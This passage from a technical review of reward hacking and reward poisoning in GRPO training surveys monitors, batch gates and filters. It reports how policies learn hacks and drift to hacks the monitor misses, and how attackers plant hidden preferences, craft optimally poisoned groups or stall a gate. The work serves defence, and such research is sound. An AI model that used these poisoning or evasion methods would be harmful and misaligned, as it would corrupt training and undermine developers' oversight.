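At a catch rate of 90%, the penalty must exceed 3.33 points. Wong and colleagues suggest 4 points, which would reduce the average to −0.1 but also penalise honest answers more when they are wrongly flagged. These averages are only a guide, because GRPO's advantages also depend on the other answers in the group.

Screening also failed because, as the monitor flagged more rollouts, fewer remained in the update and each missed hack had more influence. In one run with the judge, the answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge, which was less accurate on long answers, flagged nearly all of them. A handful of missed hacks were then enough to teach the behaviour. A pipeline that filters rollouts should therefore skip the whole batch when too few remain.

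Wong and colleagues did not test a batch gate, but their 90% monitor can be used to estimate how one would behave. If the monitor also flags 10% of clean rollouts, a clean batch of 256 produces 25.6 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8. A gate set three standard deviations above the average would skip batches with 40 or more flags. A batch with 18 hacks, or 7% of its rollouts, would produce about 40 flags on average. Skipping a batch does not change the policy, so the next batch would contain about as many hacks, and any batch that passed would probably encourage more. The gate would soon skip almost every batch, which would keep hacking rare but also stop the model from learning to program.

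With poisoned rewards, the next batch can be clean if the attacker has stopped or targets other prompts, so training can resume. But poisoning is harder to detect, because the probe and the judge detect hacking from the model's activations or code, and a false reward on an ordinary answer leaves no sign in either. Only the exact check would work without changes, because it grades each answer again.

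### Which response suits which problem

Penalties can push a policy towards hacks the monitor cannot detect. Ward and colleagues showed this in a toy question-answering task with a model of 135 million parameters. A correct answer earned 1 point, and on some prompts each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" added 0.1. The monitor could detect all of these words except "indeed". Without a defence, the model learned to use "indeed" and "actually" frequently. When the monitor's detections triggered penalties, the model consistently used "indeed". Gradient routing, their method with removable neurons, avoided this shift in all six toy environments. After they deleted the neurons, the models hacked less than those trained with any other method they tested, and did the intended task better than before training.

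In this experiment the policy produced the bad data, and penalties changed which bad data it produced. An outside attacker who falsifies rewards does not learn from penalties on the model, so penalties lose much of their advantage over dropping. Even for reward hacking, it is not settled which works better, as Opryshko and colleagues found that discarding rejected transitions worked better than replacing their rewards with large negative ones.

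A developer can also filter the data after stopping reinforcement learning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* tested this with loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks. The procedure was:

1. Train with the loophole and stop before hacking takes over, at step 10 for mathematics or step 20 for code.
2. Sample new answers to the whole training set from this checkpoint.
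3. Keep the answers with a correct final result.
4. Remove those that the fingerprints identify as hacks.
5. Fine-tune the checkpoint on the rest.

After filtering, 88% of the remaining answers passed counterfactual tests designed to expose use of the loophole, compared with 71% after filtering with a rival detector, TRACE. The fine-tuned models were more accurate and relied less on the loopholes. Part of this benefit may come from stopping early, since the filter started from a model that still solved many tasks without using the loopholes.

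### Poisoned answers in decentralised training

Blagoev and colleagues studied deliberate attacks on GRPO, but their poison was in the answers rather than the rewards. In their main experiments, four computers trained together, and an attacker controlled one of them. The attacker shared answers that reached the correct result but contained something harmful along the way, such as a false equation. The other computers correctly gave these answers full marks, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so the models learned the harmful part along with the solution.

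Without a defence, the attack that inserted the phrase "All hail to the thief" succeeded almost every time within 40 iterations. The attack using the false equation "2 + 2 = 5" reached a success rate of about 90%, and the one using code that imported a library from the attacker exceeded 50%. A fourth attack used correct but needlessly long answers and more than doubled the length of the honest models' output.

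Blagoev and colleagues also worked out how an attacker who supplies all the answers to a prompt can have the most influence. If k of K answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the GRPO advantages of the successful answers add up to

√(k(K − k))

The total advantage of the poisoned successes is largest when they make up half the group. In a group of 12, six poisoned successes have a total advantage of 6, while one alone has only 3.3. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to make half the answers poisoned solutions and the other half gibberish that scores 0. A test that uses only rewards can't distinguish such a group from one for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. The paper also advises against removing outlying rewards, because a model that is still learning a task depends on its rare successes.

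When every computer runs the same model, each can test whether its own copy could have produced the answers it receives. The honest models sample each token from the 50 most likely candidates, so a token outside these 50 shows that the answer did not come from an honest model. The check stopped the inserted phrase and the malicious library completely. According to the team's blog post, it caught only about 20% of the false equations. Blagoev and colleagues explain that "5" is a reasonably likely continuation of "2 + 2 =" in most models. The check did not stop the long answers, because the attacker had taken them from the shared model.

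When the computers run different models, this check no longer works, and a judge model reads each answer instead. The pipeline multiplies the reward by 1 if the judge accepts the answer and by 0 if it does not. A rejected answer therefore stays in the group as a failure. Blagoev and colleagues measured how many answers several judges accepted:

| Judge | False equations accepted | Inserted phrases accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
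|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, without written reasoning | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

In training, the 14-billion-parameter judge with written reasoning stopped the inserted phrase, but the false equation spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. Giving rejected answers zero reward probably helped, because it gave them a negative advantage in groups that also contained successes. Dropping those answers would not have pushed the models away from the equation.

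The judge did not stop the long answers, which were correct. Blagoev and colleagues give differing accounts of the attack on code. In their blog post, they say they could not get the judge to work on code, but in the version published in the Findings of ACL 2026, they say the defences prevented every attack except the long answers. None of the attacks was designed to evade the defences.

The judge rejected a quarter of the honest solutions in the table, so a batch gate based on it would need a threshold well above that rate.

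### A grader that supplies poisoned rewards

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues poisoned the rewards in *Insider Training*. They did the work at LASR Labs, a research programme on AI risks, and it has not been peer reviewed. They imagined an insider at an AI company who controls the grader and uses it to plant a hidden preference while training the model for a legitimate purpose.

The legitimate goal was to make Gemma-3-12B-IT give shorter answers, and the hidden goal was to make it favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. GRPO training used one score that rewarded short answers, one that rewarded coherence, and one that added 1 point for a positive statement about the target or subtracted 1 for a negative one. The attackers also replaced some of the 500 training prompts with ones that gave the model a reason to mention the target.

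The effect was measured with 50 questions comparing the target with an alternative. The original model chose the target about 20% of the time. With a quarter of the prompts poisoned, this rose above 40% by step 120 for both targets.

The defences removed suspicious prompts before training. A language-model judge checked for odd themes, a word filter checked for unusually frequent words, and a semantic filter compared the meaning of the prompts with that of a clean data set. The control removed 10% of the prompts at random. The table gives the catch rate, then the false-alarm rate, both as shares of prompts.

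| Filter | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | United Kingdom, 25% poisoned | United Kingdom with existing prompts, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Language-model judge | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

These rates imply that the semantic filter reduced the share of poisoned prompts from 25% to about 10% in the turkey attack, but only to about 24% in the attack with custom prompts about the United Kingdom. The effects on the model partly reflect this difference. All three filters weakened the turkey attack more than random removal did, but they did no better overall than the control against the attacks on the United Kingdom.

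Random removal should not weaken the attack, since it leaves the share of poisoned prompts roughly unchanged, but scores still fell after it. Chance differences between training runs could therefore explain the apparent success of the other filters. In the attack with custom prompts, the trained model chose the United Kingdom in 31% of comparisons after random removal, 37% after semantic filtering and 14% after filtering by the judge, although the judge had caught no more poisoned prompts than random removal. Draganov and colleagues conclude that neither attack nor defence clearly wins, and that results depend on the target, the attack and the filter.

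The filters also need careful calibration. With a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, the word filter flagged 77.6% of a clean set of harmful prompts, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse.

These filters did not check the rewards, so the grader could still reward praise for the target on every prompt that remained. A gate could have tested the rewards by recomputing the length score, which follows a fixed rule, and looking for differences in reward that neither length nor coherence explains. This might have revealed the poison even on prompts that looked ordinary, but the study did not try it.

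### How late detectors date the onset of hacking

A developer who rolls back needs to know when the damage began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created training runs in which the onset can be measured. In rubric-based training, a language model scores answers against written criteria. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in an answer, such as specific words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. The setup has features of poisoning, because the researchers planted the false reward, and of hacking, because the policy had to discover it.

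Six of eight runs led to hacking. In a run on medical questions with an undetected bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on the HealthBench test, below the 42.8 it scored before training. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

The researchers defined the onset as the first step at which the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The detectors saw only the prompts, answers, criteria and, in most cases, the total scores. The table shows how many steps too late (+) or too early (−) three of the detectors dated the onset.

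| Feature and task | Onset | Specialised agent | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings, medical questions | 68 | +7 | +22 | Missed |
| Particular words, medical questions | 91 | −5 | +19 | Missed |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | +16 | +35 | +53 |
| Format, instructions | 301 | +82 | −180 | −18 |
| Self-praise, medical questions | 460 | −6 | −10 | Missed |
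| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | +4 | −8 | −146 |

If a developer rolls back to a date 16 steps late, at least 16 updates that reinforced the feature remain in the model. Rolling back to a date 180 steps early discards 180 steps of mostly useful training. The harm from a late date also depends on how fast the model learns the shortcut. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. In the format run, the rise from 20% to 30% of answers took about 140 steps, so a date 82 steps late does less harm there than it would in the others. The onset in that run is also uncertain, since the 12 pairs of thresholds put it between steps 301 and 443.

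The detectors worked on logs of the training runs, so the dates do not show how soon they would have raised an alarm during live training. The specialised agent compared early answers with late ones to find what had changed, then narrowed down the step where the change began. It needs evidence from after the onset, which the model has already learned from. The fixed monitor judged each step separately and missed three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help. A batch gate also judges one step at a time, so it needs a clean reference from early in training to make the agent's comparison.

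### The studies compared

The table includes Huang and colleagues' Bait and the forecasting method of Opryshko and colleagues from the previous section.

| Study | What was corrupted | Response to flagged data | Harm contained | Learning kept | Distance from a batch gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimistic Policy Regularization* | The ranking behind a bonus | Withhold the bonus for the batch | All of it when the ranking was fully reversed | The full gain with a correct ranking | Decides per batch, but the true reward still drives the update; toy policy |
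| Huang and colleagues | A customer's reward function | Reverse the rewards in flagged groups | Nearly all in the card game, less in two other tasks | Task accuracy about the same or higher | Poisoned rewards, but the model still trains on flagged groups |
| Draganov and colleagues | Rewards and prompts | Remove prompts before training | Clearer for turkeys than for the United Kingdom | No clear loss from filtering | Poisoned rewards, but the filters never read them |
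| Blagoev and colleagues | Answers; the rewards were correct | Reject answers or set their reward to 0 | Most attacks, but not the long answers | The judge accepted 74.75% of honest solutions | Acts on single answers; no false rewards to find |
| Wong and colleagues | Rewards, through a flaw in the tests | Drop or penalise rollouts | Hacking fell from 79% to below 1% with an exact check; less reliable with other monitors | No loss with an exact check; losses with weaker monitors | Acts on single rollouts; no outside attacker |
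| Ward and colleagues | Rewards, through bonuses for certain words | Direct the updates to removable neurons | More than with any other method tested | Better at the task than before training | Uses flagged rollouts instead of skipping them |
| *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* | Rewards, through task loopholes | Remove answers before fine-tuning | Less reliance on loopholes | True accuracy rose | Filters once, after reinforcement learning has stopped |
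| Opryshko and colleagues | Rewards, through flaws in simulated tasks | Discard transitions | Nearly all on seven tasks | About the same as with the intended reward | Tests single transitions in small simulations |
| Wang and colleagues | Rewards, through a planted bonus | None; the detectors only date the onset | Not tested | HealthBench score of 36.1 instead of 47.4 in one run | Analyses training logs and blocks no updates |

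## What false alarms cost when the data are clean

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 50 of 1,000 batches, and a gate catches 80% of the poisoned batches and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The gate skips 40 poisoned batches and about 48 clean ones, and lets the other 10 poisoned batches through. More than half of the skipped batches are clean because clean batches far outnumber poisoned ones. In most training runs nobody tampers with the rewards, so every batch the gate skips in those runs is clean.

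| Poisoned batches per 1,000 | Poisoned batches skipped | Poisoned batches applied | Clean batches skipped | Clean share of all skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 48 | 54% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but also catches fewer poisoned batches. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the catch rate to 60%, the gate in the first row would skip only about 5 clean batches but let through 20 poisoned ones instead of 10.

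The lost computation is modest. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to operate simulated apps by writing and running code. Their run took 90 updates and 42 hours on 64 GPUs. A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate would have skipped four or five updates, and replacing them would have added about two hours. A gate that runs before the gradient calculation saves part of that time, but not the part spent generating rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that this limit applies to every method that selects data after generation.

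If the gate rejected clean batches at random, the false alarms would do little harm beyond the delay. False alarms do more harm when the gate rejects far more data than the poison justifies, or when it keeps rejecting the same kind of clean batch.

### Rejecting a batch for one bad rollout

Even if an attacker poisons only 0.1% of all rollouts at random, instead of the 1% in the earlier example, the chance that a batch of 1,024 contains at least one of them is

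1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ = 64%

A batch of 1,024 rollouts is realistic, since *GRPODropout* (2026) trained language models on batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each. At that size, a perfect gate that rejected every contaminated batch would discard 64% of the training data, losing about 640 clean rollouts for every false reward it kept out. The loss depends on how much data the pipeline rejects at a time.

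| What the pipeline rejects when it finds one false reward | Share of the data lost |
|---|---|
| The single rollout | 0.1% |
| Its group of 8 answers | 0.8% |
| A batch of 128 | 12% |
| A batch of 1,024 | 64% |
| A batch of 2,880, the size Pu and colleagues used | 94% |

Random contamination at this level hardly affects learning, since it lowers the factor J from the first section only to 0.998. This is another reason to leave a few bad rollouts to a sample filter. A trainer can handle the gaps this filter leaves as *GRPODropout* does, which removes selected rollouts and recentres the remaining advantages before the update. *PyVision-RL* (2026), which trains vision models that write code, generates more rollouts than it needs and then removes broken ones and groups with equal rewards, so the extra rollouts can replace the removed ones.

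The filter's benefit over the gate is smaller when there is no poison. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of clean rollouts loses as much data as a gate that wrongly skips 5% of clean batches. The filter also changes the advantages in about a third of all groups of eight, since each of those groups contains at least one wrongly flagged rollout. A gate leaves the batches it accepts unchanged.

False alarms do more damage when the pipeline gives flagged answers a reward of 0 instead of dropping them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers under random grading errors as J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a monitor wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, J falls to 0.95. The gap then shrinks by 5% if the policy succeeds half the time, but by 30% if it succeeds 95% of the time. The drop is larger at the 95% success rate because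 wrongly failed answers are almost as common as real failures.

### When the gate prefers familiar rewards

Because a gate compares each batch with its clean reference, its false alarms tend to fall on batches that are clean but unusual. Let a(B) be the probability that the gate accepts a clean batch B, and let g(B) be the gradient of that batch. The average gradient over accepted batches is

E[a·g] / E[a] = E[g] + Cov(a, g) / E[a]

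The first term on the right is the average over all clean batches. The second is the selection bias, which is zero when acceptance is independent of the gradient. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents trained with reinforcement learning, also notes that a filtered gradient is generally a biased estimate of the unfiltered one unless selection is independent of the gradients or all groups have the same gradient.

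The false-alarm rate does not reveal this bias. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clean batches train familiar skills and 100 train a new one. A gate that flags 2% of the familiar-skill batches and 32% of the new-skill batches skips 18 + 32 = 50 batches, a false-alarm rate of 5%. A gate that skipped 5% of batches at random would have the same rate, but this one removes almost a third of the updates that teach the new skill.

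Rare successes are especially likely to trigger false alarms. In Pu and colleagues' groups of 32, a lone success has an advantage of 5.57, while two successes have 3.87 each. A test that flags advantages above 4 would therefore flag every lone success and nothing else. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, lone successes make up 40% of the groups that contribute to the update. If it solves the task only 1% of the time, they make up 85%. The gate would block most of the learning on a skill just as the policy begins to acquire it. There is some reason to flag these groups, because a false 1 among 31 failures produces exactly the same advantages.

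Pu and colleagues measured how much a policy loses when its hardest training tasks are removed. Earlier studies on the same benchmark had found these tasks harmful and left them out. Pu and colleagues argue that those studies generated too few answers per task, so that there was usually no success, and the occasional success produced a large, erratic update. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight answers contains both successes and failures 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 32. In their own run with groups of 32, removing the hardest tasks lowered the share of test tasks completed from 79.5% to 73.5%. By late in training, the policy almost always solved the easier tasks, so they no longer contributed to the update. The 6-point loss comes from a single training run per setting, but it is well above the evaluation error. A gate that rejects erratic-looking batches could also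 remove the hardest tasks, without anyone having decided to do so.

The experiments in *RAGEN-2* also suggest that the choice of data matters. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes, training on the groups whose rewards varied most reached a best success rate of 44%, compared with 29% for the groups whose rewards varied least and 17% for training without a filter. This is evidence against a gate that treats uniform rewards as a sign of a healthy batch. It does not show that filtering itself is harmful, since both filters beat training without one.

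Selection can bias the updates while making them less noisy, so a developer who measures only noise could prefer a biased method. *PAIR* (2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to finish generating, and compared the resulting gradients with the exact gradient of the complete group. Plain adaptive selection had the lowest mean squared error, 0.050, but a bias of 0.0227. The paper's own method, which corrects for the chance that each pair of answers is included, cut the bias to 0.0019 but had an error of 0.145.

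This correction does not work for a gate with a fixed threshold, because the gate never accepts flagged batches and no weighting of the accepted ones can represent them. The gate could instead apply one flagged batch in ten, chosen at random, and give it ten times the weight. That would restore the average over clean batches, but poisoned batches would also influence training as much, on average, as they would without a gate.

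### A quarantine without a count

Pu and colleagues themselves excluded suspect data, for a reason unrelated to attacks. Their agent ran its own code on shared servers, and an episode could end because the agent had made a mistake or a server had failed. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from such failures, notes that a fault in the environment can change the meaning of a training sample as well as delay it. When rewards are 0 or 1, a server crash scored as 0 looks exactly like a failed attempt.

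Their rule separates the two cases by cause. If the agent writes an infinite loop or exhausts its own memory, the episode scores 0. If the server classifies the fault as its own, for example because another episode used up the memory, the pipeline removes the episode before it calculates the advantages.

The server can misattribute a fault. Suppose that in a group of 32 attempts, 12 succeed, 12 fail in ordinary ways and 8 crash because of the agent's own code. Scored correctly, the success rate is 37.5%, and each crash has an advantage of −0.77. If the server records all eight crashes as server faults and discards them, the success rate appears to be 50% and the agent never learns to avoid the code that caused them. This is an accidental version of the problem at Cursor, where the model learned to emit broken tool calls because the pipeline discarded them.

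Nobody knows how often this happened, because Pu and colleagues did not log how many episodes the rule removed. They acknowledge this, and say they could not repeat the training with every quarantined episode scored as a failure, which would have put an upper limit on the selection effect. The quarantine may have been very useful, but its harm is unmeasured. They do report that otherwise similar runs levelled off near 47% of tasks completed before they stabilised the servers, and that comparable methods reached 73% to 74% afterwards, but they cannot separate the effect of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost episodes.

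A developer could measure how a batch gate's false alarms affect training with three runs on clean data: one without the gate, one with it, and one that skips the same number of batches at random. The gap between the first and third runs gives the effect of fewer updates, and the gap between the second and third gives the effect of the gate's choices. Gholipour and colleagues recommend such a random control and found it in only one of the early-stopping methods they surveyed. That method, ESPO, ends an answer early if it looks unlikely to succeed. It scored 46.28% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 42.4% for stopping answers at random at the same rate. ESPO's choices therefore helped, although it sometimes stopped answers that would have succeeded (at a rate of 2.7%). A batch gate could do better or worse than random skipping.

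### A measured curve of stricter gating

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a gate and measured both hacking and useful performance. Their gate scales each answer's reward and never skips a batch.

They first train a "Hacker", a language model that looks for answers that a fixed reward model overrates. An "Auditor", a small classifier, learns to distinguish these answers from good ones using the reward model's internal activations. In the second stage, the Auditor gates the rewards of the model that the developer wants to train:

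R_gated = R · A^γ

Here R is the original reward and A is the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the answer is genuine. The exponent γ sets the severity, and at γ = 0 the gate has no effect. For example, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward at γ = 2, while one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%.

As Beigi and colleagues raised γ from zero, hacking fell and useful performance improved. Past a certain point, hacking kept falling, but the gate also began to suppress genuine behaviour. The best value was 2 for sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) and for excessive length, and 3 for cheating on programming tests. The table compares results for Llama-3.1-8B at those values with results for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without the gate.

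| Problem | Hacking, PPO | Hacking, gated | Useful performance, PPO | Useful performance, gated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 67.6% | 36.4% | Helpfulness 79.2 | 78.6 | 6.8% |
| Excessive length | 341 tokens | 157 tokens | Match with reference summaries 24.1 | 25.0 | 4.4% |
| Cheating on tests | 56.9% | 18.4% | Problems solved 37.1% | 38.4% | 5.6% |

Even at the best settings, the gate reduced the rewards of genuine answers. Among answers with high original rewards, genuine ones kept 79% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. The cuts were unequal, whereas an equal cut for every answer would have done little harm and, under GRPO, would have cancelled out completely. The rank correlation between the original and gated rewards of genuine answers was only 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that the gate had kept their order. Some of this reordering may correct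 errors in the reward model, but some probably teaches the model being trained the wrong preference between two genuine answers.

The initial improvement occurs only when there are hacks to suppress. All three tasks used reward models with exploitable flaws, so the curve does not show how much gating clean rewards would reduce performance. With no bad rewards to remove, a gate can only leave performance unchanged or reduce it, except by chance. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' experiments, in which less accurate monitors lowered programming performance. The curve should still have the same shape for a batch gate's threshold, and a developer could find the turning point in the same way, by testing several thresholds and measuring genuine performance at each.

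### Stalled training and forced skips

Skipping a batch leaves the policy unchanged, whereas scaling its rewards still allows an update. So if something about the current policy's clean batches triggers the test and the gate skips one, the next batch will probably trigger it too. If the gate flags a share r of the current policy's batches, each update takes 1/(1 − r) batches on average, which is 1.05 batches at 5%, 2 at 50% and 20 at 95%. Pu and colleagues' steps took 28 minutes on average, so at 95% each update could take over nine hours.

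The gate can keep skipping clean batches because the policy has improved. Suppose several accepted updates teach the policy a technique that raises its success rate on geometry problems from 10% to 60%. The gate compares the new rewards with a reference from before the change and skips the batch. Neither the policy nor the reference changes during a skip, so the next batch looks just as unusual. False alarms can also cluster at the start of training, when Bait flagged as many as 75% of harmless groups because the policy solved almost nothing.

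An attacker can cause a stall on purpose. In the earlier example, the gate skips a batch of 128 rollouts if a monitor flags at least 14 of them, and a clean batch produces 6.4 flags on average. An attacker who controls 12 rollouts in each batch and makes them all look suspicious would make the gate skip 98% of batches. If the gate rejects any contamination, one rollout per batch is enough. These rollouts needn't teach the model anything harmful, so the attacker can use crude ones, such as answers with a reward of 1,000.

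The pipeline can defend against crude triggers by removing out-of-range rewards before the gate counts anything. If it records which computer or account supplied each rollout, it can also exclude a source that causes many flags and keep the rest of the batch. An attacker with many accounts can spread the flags among them, and an attacker could get honest contributors excluded by framing them.

### Remedies and the risks they reopen

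Every way of recovering clean batches gives poisoned ones another chance.

| Remedy | What it recovers | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grade the flagged batch with a better verifier | Batches with correct rewards | Blind spots or tampering in that verifier |
| Collect new rollouts and test again | Batches flagged by chance | Extra attempts for the attacker |
| Return skipped prompts to the queue | Practice on prompts the gate rejected | Prompts the attacker can target again |
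| Apply a batch after a fixed number of skips | Progress after a stall | A guaranteed update for an attacker who persists |
| Pause for a person after a fixed number of skips | A correct decision, if the person finds the cause | A way for the attacker to stop training |

Re-grading flagged batches recovers the most clean data with the least exposure to poisoned data. Suppose each of the 50 poisoned batches in the opening example contains 1% false rewards, and the pipeline re-grades 300 random rollouts from each flagged batch, skipping the batch if it finds a false reward. It finds at least one in 95% of the flagged poisoned batches, so it skips 38 poisoned batches instead of 40. If the better verifier makes no mistakes, the pipeline restores all 48 flagged clean batches. This requires little extra grading because only flagged batches are checked. In a completely clean run, the pipeline would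 re-grade about 1.5% of all rollouts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a related scheme that keeps a fast rule-based checker as the main source of rewards and sends answers marked wrong to a small language model for "appeals". This addresses correct answers that the checker rejects because of their format, but it also lets an answer earn a reward by fooling the language model. The scheme never reviews wrong answers that the checker marks correct.

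Retrying after a rejection gives much weaker protection. If the gate tests a second, independent batch after each rejection, it loses only 0.25% of the clean updates instead of 5%. But an attacker who poisons the second batch too gets past the gate 36% of the time instead of 20%. In the opening example, 18 poisoned batches would get through instead of 10. With three attempts, nearly half would.

Gholipour and colleagues warn that once a pipeline permanently removes a prompt, nobody can detect whether the policy later gets worse at it. Returning skipped prompts to the queue avoids this problem. A fixed limit on how often each prompt can return would keep the attacker from repeating an attack through the queue indefinitely.

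A cap on consecutive skips needs a rule for what happens at the cap. If the pipeline automatically applies the next batch after three skips, even a perfect gate lets through every fourth batch of a continuous attack. It is safer to pause training at the cap. *RAGEN-2* uses a similar rule for a different problem, ending training if the variance of the rewards stays below 10% of its early level for five consecutive iterations. If a gate has independent false alarms at a 5% rate, the chance that any given five batches all trigger it is about one in three million, so a pause after five skips would almost never interrupt a healthy run by chance. When a pause does happen, the cause is probably an attack, a fault, a change in the data or a new skill, and a person has to work out which.

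## When poisoned rewards get through

Poisoned rewards that pass the gate give the developer no warning, whereas a pause in training at least shows that something needs attention. A better threshold will not always stop these rewards. The log may lack the information needed to detect them, the clean reference may have been wrong from the start, or the few poisoned batches that pass may be enough to change the policy. Sometimes every reward is correct and the poison is in another part of the training setup.

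### Errors that leave no trace in the log

Suppose two programs pass the tests for a coding task, but one would fail on inputs the tests leave out. The log records a reward of 1 for both, as it would if both were correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no monitor can reliably detect such errors from the training log alone, however complete the log is.

In the paper's setup, the verifier gives answer y on prompt x a reward R(x, y) of 0 or 1, and c(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier stays the same throughout training and accepts every correct answer, so c is never greater than R. Training gets information about correctness only through R. The log may contain the prompts, answers, rewards, model parameters, gradients and anything computed from them.

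Many versions of c fit the same verifier. If it accepts n different answers to a prompt, each could be right or wrong, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities for that prompt alone. The proof compares a world in which every accepted answer is correct with a world in which some are wrong. The same pipeline trains the same model in both, with the same random numbers:

1. Before the first update, the two logs are identical.
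2. If the logs are identical up to some step, the pipeline draws the same prompt in both worlds, and the policy gives the same answer.
3. The verifier is the same, so it returns the same reward, and the pipeline makes the same update.
4. The logs are therefore still identical after that step, and so on for the whole run.

A monitor that reads only the log can't distinguish the two worlds, although it should raise an alarm only in the one with errors. Its catch rate in that world therefore equals its false-alarm rate in the world without errors, so reducing false alarms to zero also reduces the catch rate to zero.

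Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough to identify them reliably. For any monitor and any accepted answer, some compatible version of c makes the monitor mislabel that answer with probability at least one half. The paper also proves that no method of adjusting the updates from the log alone is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer. Two compatible versions of c can swap which answers are right and which are wrong, so an adjustment that helps under one does harm under the other.

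The proof applies when a falsified answer key or test suite is in place for the whole run. It does not need the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct answer, since allowing false rejections only adds more possible versions of c. It does not cover an attacker who starts midway, because the rewards then change, and the change may be visible in the log. The proof also rules out only a guarantee that holds for every version of c. A developer who knows something about the task can exclude many of these versions, and planted answers, re-grading and a second judge provide information that is not in the log.

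The language-model experiment shows how bad an undetectable error can be. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. By the end of this run, which was mentioned earlier, the verifier accepted nearly every answer, but only 2.2% were correct.

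The paper's remedy is to audit some accepted answers, which reveals whether they are really correct, and to use the results to correct the update:

dθ/dt = g − λP∇p_A

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g for the gradient of the average reward, p_A for the probability that the policy gives one of the wrong answers found by the audits, and λ for the strength of the correction. P removes the part of the correction along g. Without P, pushing the policy away from wrong answers can make correct ones rarer too, because both depend on the same parameters. In a bandit experiment with a neural network, the correction without P at first made both wrong and correct answers less likely. With P, total acceptance keeps growing at its current rate, so any probability the correction removes from the wrong answers goes to the correct ones.

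The guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. Accepted errors then become rarer whenever

λ‖P∇p_H‖² > ∇p_H · g

where p_H is the probability of an accepted error. The left side is the push from the correction and the right side is the pressure from the reward. In practice, partial audits also worked on the digit task. When the researchers audited every accepted answer, the model reached 97.2% correct answers on test prompts, and when they audited a random quarter, it reached 95.2%. These audits made no mistakes, and the model was small and trained for only 20 rounds.

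A batch gate can use the same audits to decide which batches to skip. However, skipping can only stop wrong answers from spreading, while the correction makes them rarer.

### When a small dose is enough

Even with outside evidence, a gate with a catch rate of c lets a share 1 − c of the poisoned batches through. If a share s of all batches is poisoned and there are no false alarms, the poisoned share of the batches that the model learns from is

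s(1 − c) / (s(1 − c) + 1 − s)

With s = 20% and c = 80%, this is 4.8%. The catch rate can be much lower against attacks designed to evade the test. Examples include outliers that mask each other, bandit attacks that stay within the homogeneity test's intervals, and customers who mix harmful and random rewards to get past Bait.

Whether the remaining poison matters depends on how much better the honest behaviour is than the behaviour the attacker wants. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. Their attacker knows the environment and the learner's table and may change every reward by up to Δ. However he does so, each estimate eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its correct value, where γ is the discount factor.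 The best action's estimate can fall by that much and the runner-up's can rise by that much, so the order survives if the gap between them is more than twice as large. The learner therefore ends up with the best policy if

Δ < (1 − γ)/2 · (smallest gap between the best action and the runner-up in any state)

They also prove that the attacker can impose his target policy if

Δ > (1 + γ)/2 · (largest gap between the best unwanted action and the best wanted action in any targeted state)

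With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 1 in every state, an attacker limited to changes below 0.05 must fail, and one who can make changes above 0.95 can succeed. The bounds don't determine whether an attacker whose limit is between these values can succeed.

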